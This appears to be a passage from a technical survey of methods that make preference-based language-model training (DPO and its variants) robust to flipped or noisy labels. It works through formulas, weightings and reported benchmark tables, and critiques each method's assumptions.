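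They applied the same corrections to reward models, for which $m$ is the difference between the two scores, $r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$. They trained a reward model on the noisy pairs, then used it to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the mean sentiment score of the finished reviews, out of a maximum of 1.

| Training method | Clean labels | Noisy, no correction | Noisy, conservative | Noisy, robust |
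|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, after 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The standard deviation of the scores for plain DPO was 0.32, which is what a mix of 88% ones and 12% zeros would give. So the typical failure was probably a negative review rather than a lukewarm one. Failures occurred about one time in eight with plain DPO and about one in six with cDPO. rDPO scored 0.99 from step 200 onwards, while plain DPO dropped from 0.93 to 0.72 between steps 200 and 400 before recovering. Two other losses without a noise correction, IPO and SLiC, ended at 0.82 and 0.90.

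The poor result for cDPO fits the arithmetic. At a flip rate of 40%, smoothing raises the effective rate to 48%, and the average gradient reaches zero at a margin of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for plain DPO, so the model hardly moves from where it started. Liang and colleagues also judged label smoothing only marginally helpful, arguing that the wrong labels remain in the training data.

For reward models, though, smoothing helped, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87. This may be because smoothing keeps the reward model from memorizing flipped pairs, while reinforcement learning can still follow small differences in reward. Wang and colleagues used the same smoothed loss for reward models earlier in 2024 and also reported better results on noisy data.

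The film-review task suits rDPO very well. The errors were the random flips that the method assumes, the researchers had set the flip rate themselves, and the pairs had clear winners. By the formula above, 10,000 pairs at a flip rate of 40% are worth only about 400 clean ones, but that was evidently enough to teach a model to be positive. If each step used 16 pairs, training covered the data only 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorize it. The sentiment score also does not penalize excessive praise, so the results would not have shown whether margins grew too large.

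The second experiment used real labels, from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), whose flip rate nobody knows. Chowdhury and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the one that raters had chosen. They report the improvement over the model before preference training:

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
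|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same as before, but rDPO leads plain DPO by only 2 and 5 points, and the results have no error bars. Both judges are LLMs, which may share some of the raters' biases.

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on preference data with 10 to 40% of the labels flipped. They got better results by correcting the labels themselves than by using cDPO or rDPO. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) adapted the rDPO formula to a form of DPO that scores each segment of a response. They doubted that raters in this setting would swap whole responses, so they also modelled small errors in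 the segment scores.

### Choosing epsilon and getting it wrong

In an experiment with artificial flips, the researcher knows $\epsilon$. On real data, a developer can estimate it from an audit or try several values and keep the best. Kong and colleagues describe both cDPO and rDPO as needing a clean validation set to choose $\epsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues chose it without one on the Anthropic dialogues. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and kept 0.1 because it gave the highest share of test pairs with a positive margin.

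The test labels also contain errors, but if these are random flips, the model with the better ranking still scores higher on average, because a model that ranks a share $A$ of pairs correctly agrees with a share $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)A$ of the noisy labels. If the errors are systematic, a model can score higher by reproducing them. The choice of value also slightly favored rDPO, since cDPO used the value that had worked best for rDPO and was not tuned separately.

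A value chosen this way is a training setting and need not equal the flip rate. For the same dialogues, the estimates from *RLTHF* (at least an eighth) and Cleanlab (39%) are both higher. Still, 0.1 has become a common starting point. Hugging Face gives it as the typical value for rDPO and attributes the recommendation to Chowdhury and colleagues, who support it with only this dataset. The software's default is zero, which makes rDPO identical to plain DPO, so a developer who selects rDPO without setting the rate gets no correction. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* offered cDPO through the same setting, but the current version mentions the setting only for rDPO and one other method. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also has code for the cDPO loss.

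What happens if the guess is wrong? Suppose the true flip rate is $\epsilon$ and the developer enters $\epsilon'$. Averaging the rDPO loss over the flips gives $\ell(m) + sm$, with

$$s = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon'}{1 - 2\epsilon'}.$$

This has the same form as the correction for a checker's mistakes in an audit. If the guess is too low, $s$ is positive and acts as a leftover flip rate. If it is too high, $s$ is negative, and the model learns preferences stronger than the real ones. The table shows the probability a model would learn for a preference whose true probability is 0.80, when 20% of labels are flipped, data are plentiful and the model does not memorize.

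| Rate entered | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 40% | no limit | 0.54 |

rDPO's probability is off by 0.07 when the guessed error rate is ten points too low, and by 0.15 when it is ten points too high. At a guess of 40%, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps increasing the margin even if the model memorizes nothing. cDPO's probability is too low at every setting, but it never reverses the preference.

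For rDPO, it is therefore safer to guess a low error rate. The earlier audit estimated the rate at 19%, with an interval of 11 to 26%. If a developer enters 19% when the true rate is 11%, rDPO will push any preference with a true probability of 0.9 or more towards an unlimited margin. If they enter 11% when the true rate is 26%, rDPO still reduces the effective flip rate to 19%. Neither choice helps if the errors are concentrated on certain pairs, because a single rate corrects those pairs too little and the rest too much.

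## Losses that limit the pull of pairs the model disagrees with

cDPO and rDPO both need a flip rate, but another group of losses works without one. These losses reduce a pair's weight once the model strongly contradicts its label, on the assumption that such labels are more often wrong than right. DPO does the opposite and gives these pairs the most weight.

### The symmetry condition

The theory comes from classification. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the condition is

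$$\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = K.$$

Let $m$ be the margin in the correct direction, and suppose that labels flip at random at rate $\epsilon$. A pair then costs $\ell(m)$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and $\ell(-m) = K - \ell(m)$ with probability $\epsilon$. If $R$ is a model's average loss on clean labels (its clean risk), its average loss on noisy labels is

$$(1-\epsilon)R + \epsilon(K - R) = (1-2\epsilon)R + \epsilon K.$$

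The last term is the same for every model, and the factor $1-2\epsilon$ is positive when the flip rate is below one half. At any such rate, the model with the lowest clean risk therefore also has the lowest noisy risk.

Absolute error, the gap between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the label, meets the condition. It equals $1-\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$, and its values for the two possible labels always add up to 1 because $\sigma(-m) + \sigma(m) = 1$. DPO's log loss does not meet the condition, since its two values add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and to 4.04 at a margin of 4. On noisy labels, a model can therefore lower its log loss by keeping margins small.

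Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 88% to 65% under log loss and from 88% to 74% under absolute error. But absolute error did worse on a set of news articles with clean labels, reaching 87% accuracy compared with 91% for log loss.

The guarantee partly extends to flip rates that vary from pair to pair. If some model has zero loss on clean labels, it also has the lowest noisy risk as long as no pair's flip rate reaches one half. If the best clean risk is $\rho$, the model trained on noisy labels has a clean risk of at most $\rho/(1-2\epsilon_{\max})$, where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate. For $\rho = 0.05$ and a highest flip rate of 40%, the bound is 0.25. Debiasing data can exceed the one-half limit, because when developers hide the image to obtain a "wrong" answer, most labels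 on ordinary subjects may be wrong.

Absolute error also discards the strength of a preference. Liang and colleagues proved that minimizing it gives a probability of 1 to whichever response the majority prefers. If raters split 60 to 40 because they want different things, the model learns only the preference of the 60%.

### Between log loss and absolute error

A family of losses connects the two:

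$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-\sigma(m)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

Its usual name is generalized cross-entropy, or the negative Box-Cox form. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes $-\log\sigma(m)$, and at $q = 1$ it is absolute error. Zhang and colleagues use it with DPO and choose $q$ from the data, but a developer can also fix it. Differentiating gives the weight

$$w_q = \sigma(m)^q\,\sigma(-m).$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the label, raised to the power $q$. It shrinks the weight of labels with low probability. The second factor is the DPO weight.

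| Margin $m$ | DPO | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The weight peaks at $m = \log q$, which is −0.69 for $q = 0.5$ and 0 for $q = 1$ (absolute error). In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs, ten of them flipped, the flipped pairs had 45% of the total weight under DPO at a margin of 2. They have 23% with $q = 0.5$ and 10%, the same as their share of the data, with $q = 1$. DPO stopped learning in that example at a margin of 2.2, where the pull of the flipped pairs balanced that of the others. With this loss, the balance point is $(\log 9)/(1-q)$, which is 4.4 for $q = 0.5$, and the margin can grow without limit for $q = 1$.

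The same calculation shows that the loss changes the strength of preferences, because the model's odds are the odds in the observed labels raised to the power $1/(1-q)$. The table gives the probability a model would learn if it had plenty of data and did not memorize it.

| True preference | DPO, 20% flips | $q=0.5$, 20% flips | $q=0.5$, no flips | $q=1$, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 1 |
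| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |

At $q = 0.5$, the sharpening roughly cancels the effect of 20% flips, but on clean labels it exaggerates every preference. For close pairs, the sharpening cancels the effect of flips when $q = 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate. Choosing $q$ therefore still involves guessing the flip rate, unless the developer cares only which response ranks higher.

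The main drawback is that the loss down-weights hard but correct pairs as much as flipped ones. Suppose a developer mixes a few debiasing pairs into a large general dataset whose raters like long answers. The model learns from the general pairs to favor length, so the margin falls below zero on debiasing pairs whose fair answer is shorter. DPO raises the weight of those pairs until the model learns the exception, while absolute error lowers it, so the model may never learn the exception. Training order also matters because all pairs start with equal weight, and the patterns the model learns first determine which later pairs it treats as wrong.

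Learning is also slower. Under absolute error, each pair's weight starts at 0.25, half its weight under DPO, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can leave the model undertrained.

### Symmetric losses on preference pairs

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replaced DPO's log loss with symmetric losses in a method called SymPO. Besides absolute error, they tried the unhinged loss, $1-m$, and the ramp loss, a piecewise-linear version of absolute error that is flat beyond margins of 1 and −1. The unhinged loss gives every pair the same weight at every margin, like the unweighted DPO that can make models degenerate. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss. A symmetric loss that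 limits the pull of contradicted pairs must therefore be non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

Their first test used 100 training passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit usually wins. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 90% to 58% under log loss, from 91% to 69% under absolute error and from 78% to 62% under the unhinged loss. Absolute error was the most accurate of the three with flipped labels but still lost 22 points. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a network trained on each pair 100 times can memorize many of the flips.

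In the second test, Llama-3.2-3B trained for one pass over 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
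| rDPO, given the true rate | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Absolute error | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Absolute error did best in every column. rDPO was no better than plain DPO even with the correct flip rate, though it had a large lead on film reviews.

Nishimori and colleagues also allow error rates to depend on which position holds the better response. This works if the order is random, because the errors then average out. It does not cover their own example of a rater who always favors GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. That rater is wrong whenever GPT-4's answer is worse, so the errors depend on the content of the responses.

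### Dr. DPO: weighting pairs within a batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, arrived at almost the same loss from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on a reweighted version of the data instead of the data as they stand. For $n$ pairs, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big),$$

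where $\beta'$ is a new constant, separate from DPO's $\beta$. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\,\sigma(-m)}{\text{mean of } \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

With $q = 1/\beta'$, the numerator is the weight from generalized cross-entropy. Both losses fall when the average of $\sigma(m_i)^q$ rises, so the same model minimizes both over a whole dataset. The default, $\beta' = 1$, corresponds to absolute error. In practice, the mean is taken over a small batch of pairs. Dividing by it removes the slow start, since the weight is 0.5 when all margins are zero, as in DPO.

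Dr. DPO's formula puts more weight on the pairs that fit best. Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, but standard robust optimization would do that by putting more weight on the pairs that fit worst, including flipped ones.

The only new setting is $\beta'$. Noisier data call for a lower value, but Wu and colleagues recommend leaving it at 1. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of labels flipped, then measured how often it ranked held-out pairs as raters had, and how often GPT-4 preferred its reply to the raters' chosen one. Both are in percent:

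| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO's win rate was five points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. Flipping labels should not help, so these win rates probably vary by several points from run to run, and the lead of almost 13 points over DPO may be partly due to chance. In a later test on multilingual dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* reports a smaller lead for Dr. DPO over DPO, 2.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points with a 12-billion-parameter one.

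### ROPO: a mixed loss and repeated filtering

Losses that learn too little can be combined with log loss, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) notes in an overview. ROPO, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this for preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The fraction in front only scales the loss so that the largest weight is 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly absolute error dominates. At the recommended $\alpha = 14$, the weight is 1.00 at a margin of 0, 0.59 at −2 and 0.31 at −4. The log term keeps the weight from falling below 0.25 at negative margins, so the model can still learn from pairs it strongly disagrees with.

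ROPO alternates training with filtering. After each round it ranks the pairs by their loss, drops the share $\rho$ with the highest losses, and trains on the rest. This works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than correct ones before training is complete. Liang and colleagues calculated that, with a flip rate of 30% and preferences of 60 to 40, this requires the model's probabilities to be within 4 percentage points of their final values under DPO, but only within 50 under absolute error. In one summarization run, flipped pairs made up 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest losses under DPO, and 60% under ROPO.

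Filtering can also remove prompts that matter. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter drops because its label is wrong. To keep such prompts, ROPO has the model write three new responses to each one, labels them as worse than both original responses, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. This rule can create new errors, because it labels a fair new response as worse even when both original responses are stereotyped.

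A developer has to choose $\alpha$ and $\rho$. Of the values tried, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 14$ worked best without added noise. For dialogue a smaller $\alpha$ was better, and for summaries a larger one. The main tests used Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on two dialogue datasets and one of Reddit summaries, with 0, 20 or 40% of labels flipped and GPT-4 as judge. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues added the parts one at a time (win rates in percent):

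| Method | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, the loss alone added 3.7 points and filtering added 1.7. The new responses helped most when no labels had been flipped, which suggests that they help in some way other than protecting against noise.

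The lead was much larger on summaries. Llama-2-7B trained with ROPO won 79% of comparisons with either 0 or 40% of labels flipped, while its win rate with DPO fell from 57% to 35%. Liang and colleagues take the full method's 22-point lead with no labels flipped as a sign of noise in the original data, though the extra pairs could also explain it. Nishimori and colleagues later tested ROPO's loss without the filtering and new responses. It beat DPO by two to three points at both flip rates, and plain absolute error did about as well or better.

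### Hölder-DPO: removing the influence of flipped pairs

Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, aims for what statisticians call the redescending property. The influence of a flipped pair should fall to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. The loss and its weight are

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}, \qquad w = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2.$$

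At the default $\gamma = 2$, the weight is the same at $m$ and $-m$, and the losses on a label and its reverse always add up to −1. The default is therefore a symmetric loss, so the guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues proved applies to it. It reduces large weights more sharply than absolute error does. The next table divides each weight by its value at a margin of 0 to compare only the shapes. For Dr. DPO, the table also holds the batch average fixed.

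| Margin $m$ | DPO | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* presents Hölder-DPO as the first method with the redescending property and lists Dr. DPO among those without it. That conflicts with the gradient Wu and colleagues derived for Dr. DPO, in which the weight of a pair the model disagrees with also goes to zero. The weight falls faster in Hölder-DPO, so the model stops learning sooner from hard pairs with correct labels.

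The trained model also yields an estimate of the flip rate without any clean labels. If $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ is the probability of each label, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(p)\,\text{mean}(p^{\gamma})}{\text{mean}(p^{1+\gamma})}.$$

The estimate equals the flip rate if the model gives flipped labels a probability near 0 and all correct labels the same higher probability. But any differences in probability among correct labels also count as error. For example, if no labels are flipped but the model gives half of them a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.60, because raters are divided on the second half, the estimate at $\gamma = 2$ is 9%.

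The main test repeats Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment with three passes over the data. With 40% of labels flipped, the choice of $\gamma$ had these effects:

| $\gamma$ | Mean sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged pairs that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% |

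Sentiment scores vary little above $\gamma = 1$, so the default is a reasonable choice for training. The estimated flip rate depends much more on $\gamma$, and at the default the estimate missed two-fifths of the flips. This makes the method's estimate for HH-RLHF, a flip rate of about 25%, hard to interpret. Many of the HH-RLHF pairs it flagged came from harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so neither label would have been right.

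Hölder-DPO outscored rDPO on the film reviews, but in Chowdhury and colleagues' run rDPO reached 0.99, higher than any score in the table. Their training was shorter, which gave the model less time to memorize flips. On the multilingual dialogues with 40% flips, Hölder-DPO won 63% and 65% of comparisons for the two models, compared with 58% and 60% for DPO, and rDPO did slightly worse than DPO. Detection of flipped pairs was almost perfect on HH_Golden, where the two responses come from visibly different sources, which makes swaps easy to spot. This difference would not help detect a debiasing pair whose rejected response comes from the expected source but happens to be right.

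### Weights for single tokens and learned weights

All these losses give each response a single weight, although a bad response can contain good sentences. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights each token position separately. In its analysis, the ideal weight falls exponentially with the flip probability times the size of that position's gradient. Neither is practical to compute for every token, so *PORT* instead ranks all tokens in a batch by how probable the model finds them, then compares the chosen and rejected responses position by position. It reduces the weight of suspect positions, where the rejected token ranks far above the chosen one. The paper reports better results than whole-response methods on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, with almost no extra computation.

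This rule could work against debiasing. If a model gives "warm" a high probability in a letter about a woman, a correctly labelled pair will have "warm" in the rejected letter and a less probable word, such as "skilled", in the chosen one. The method would discount the words the model should learn from the pair. DPO's margin avoids this at the start of training because it compares the model's probabilities with those of its reference, which are the same at that point. The comparison by position is also rough, since two responses rarely line up word for word.

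Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, replace the fixed formula with a small network that learns how much weight to give each pair. They have no clean labels to train the network on, so they train it to keep the model's preferences stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. They report the clearest gains at medium and high flip rates. However, stability is a weak guide to social bias, because a model that prefers the stereotyped answer under both wordings is also stable.

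## Deciding pair by pair whether to keep, discount or reverse a label

The losses above can discount a flipped pair, but they can't recover the correct preference from it. If a label is known to be wrong, reversing it shows which response is better. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore use the model's own margin during training to decide how to treat each label. They keep labels that fit the margin, discount doubtful ones and sometimes train on the reversed label.

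The simplest version applies Bayes' rule. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a flip rate $\epsilon$. The probability that a label is correct, given the margin, is then

$$c = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

For a rater who errs on 20% of pairs, this gives 80% at $m = 0$, 35% at $m = -2$ and 7% at $m = -4$. RE-PO trains on both orders of the pair, with weight $c$ on the given label and $1-c$ on its reverse. It then resets each rater's flip rate to the average of $1-c$ over that rater's labels and repeats the two steps throughout training.

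RE-PO discounts contradicted labels and reverses only those of raters who are usually wrong. The net pull on the margin is $c - \sigma(m)$, which stays positive for any rater who is right more often than not, although Cao and colleagues describe a low $c$ as turning the update around. In the example, the pull at $m = -2$ is 0.23, compared with 0.88 under DPO. Cao and colleagues proved that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability if the model already gives every preference its correct probability. In their tests on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chatbot prompts, RE-PO raised win rates by up to 7 points.

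### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, does reverse labels. It starts with plain DPO for the first 7% of training, because early margins contain little information. After that, each step standardizes the margin:

$$z = \frac{m - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins. The method then splits the pair's weight into three shares that add up to 1. At the default settings,

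$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto e^{z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto e^{-|z|/1.15}.$$

The full formula also multiplies each share by a fixed starting weight. If the three starting weights are equal, the shares are:

| Standardized margin $z$ | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
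| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

The shares mix three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log(1+e^{|m|}).$$

The first is the DPO loss, and the second is the same loss on the reversed label. The third is smallest at $m = 0$, so it pulls the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO then blends the mixture with plain DPO, giving the mixture up to 85% of the weight when one share clearly dominates and none when all three are equal. At $z = -1$, about 70% of the total weight goes to the reversed label and 26% to the original. The shares are treated as constants during the update, so the model can't lower its loss by reclassifying pairs.

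Subtracting the mean can cause the update to lower a pair's margin even when the model agrees with the label. If recent margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets $z = -0.5$, and with equal starting weights the update lowers its margin. PLC-DPO can therefore treat far more labels as suspect than are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in one test, "flipped" was the largest share on 26% of pairs.

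Tied pairs get almost the same treatment as other pairs. On MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per pair, the average tied share was 0.08 where raters were unanimous and 0.10 where most chose a tie. Cho and colleagues also created exact ties by pairing responses with equal scores. A model trained without these ties gave them an average flipped share of 0.19 and a tied share of 0.09, so it treated them more like errors than ties.

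The method loses most of its advantage over DPO when it can't reverse labels. Across four sets of prompts, the full method won 59% of comparisons with DPO. It won 58% without the tied state, 52% without the flipped state, and 49% without the DPO start and the blending.

### RW-DPO: one reliability weight per pair

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues proposed in October 2026, leaves most labels alone. Each pair has a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of its label is

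$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the probability is always one half, so the model learns nothing from the pair. At $w = 0$ the model learns the reversed label.

This is the formula for random flips with a separate flip rate for every pair, which makes it too flexible to use alone. The weight that fits best is 0 as soon as the margin is negative, however slightly. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering the weight. With $u = -\log w$, it is

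$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda, \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda. \end{cases}$$

The penalty for lowering a weight grows fastest as the weight first drops below 1, at a rate of $\lambda$ per unit of $u$. Mild disagreement between the model and the label is too small to outweigh this penalty, so the weight stays at exactly 1. As the weight falls further, the penalty grows more slowly, and it stops growing below the saturation weight, $e^{-a\lambda}$. A weight below that level goes to 0 at the next update if the model still disagrees with the label.

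A developer chooses the saturation weight and a cut $c = \log(1+\lambda)$, which sets how strongly the model must disagree with a label before the pair's weight changes. RW-DPO measures disagreement with a scaled margin, which is the margin divided by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative value always means that the model disagrees with the label. Each pair starts at $w = 1$ and keeps this full weight as long as its scaled margin is above $-c$.

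For example, with a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, a pair with a scaled margin of −1.5 settles at a weight of 0.71. For a pair with a scaled margin of −4, successive updates lower the weight to 0.64, 0.53, 0.46, 0.38, 0.26 and then 0, after which the pair trains the model against its label. The boundary between discounting and reversal is a scaled margin of −1.87. With a much lower saturation weight, no label can be reversed, and even the most contradicted pairs settle at a weight above one half.

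RW-DPO also needs to start with plain DPO. For any model that fits the labels with every weight at 1, there is an exact mirror image that ranks every pair the other way with every weight at 0, and the two fit the data equally well. The penalty gives the mirror image a higher loss, and the DPO start puts training closer to the model that agrees with the labels.

### What a single label can reveal

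Suppose the true margin $d$ of a pair is known. A correctly recorded label favors the better response with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped one with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. The best one can do is to call a label flipped when it favors the worse response. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely to begin with, Luo and colleagues showed that this guess is wrong with probability

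$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

That is 50% at $d = 0$, 27% at $d = 1$, 12% at $d = 2$ and 2% at $d = 4$. Finding every flip in a dataset without a mistake requires margins that grow with the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 9 for 10,000 pairs. A real model does worse, because its margins are only estimates.

When flips are rare, there is even less reason to suspect a label. At a flip rate of 10% and a true margin of 2, a label for the worse response is an ordinary disagreement 55% of the time and a flip 45% of the time, so reversing it would be wrong more often than right. At a margin of 4, the chance that such a label is a flip rises to 86%.

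When two responses are nearly tied, no method can tell a flipped label from an honest choice using one label. A single such error does little harm, since neither response is much better. But social bias often consists of small differences that recur across many responses, such as reference letters that look harmless individually. Developers need several raters per pair to label near-ties reliably.

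In simulations by Luo and colleagues, flipped labels were easier to detect on clear pairs. When flips occurred only at true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO discounted 95% of them, and 91% of the labels it discounted were flips. PLC-DPO caught 99% of the flips, but only 35% of the labels it treated as flipped had been flipped.

To defend against an attacker who flips labels, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. They then remove or discount the $K$ pairs whose reversal would change the training gradient most, without trying to detect which labels were flipped.

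### PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on 57 combinations of training data, model and test prompts. A reward model compared each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the same data. The table gives average win rates in percent for PLC-DPO and two of its five competitors.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
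| HH_Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO has the best overall average, five points ahead of the next method, but its lead depends on the dataset. It comes second on HH_Golden, barely beats ROPO on UltraFeedback, and roughly matches plain DPO on the two cleaner datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. It loses to DPO in eight combinations, all with Qwen2.5-7B trained on one of these two cleaner datasets. Its lowest win rate is 41.2%, on MT-Bench, but that test has only 80 prompts, so chance could shift a win rate by five or six points.

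Most results also come from a single training run. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of the UltraFeedback comparison with three random seeds, PLC-DPO led ROPO by about one point on one set of prompts and trailed it by one point on another. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, it led by eight points, with a standard deviation of seven points between runs.

The runner-up may not be the rDPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Cho and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues when they review robust losses, but for the "rDPO" in their experiments they cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). That paper deals with models that learn to write longer answers, not with wrong labels. If that citation is right, the 57 comparisons don't include the noise-corrected loss.

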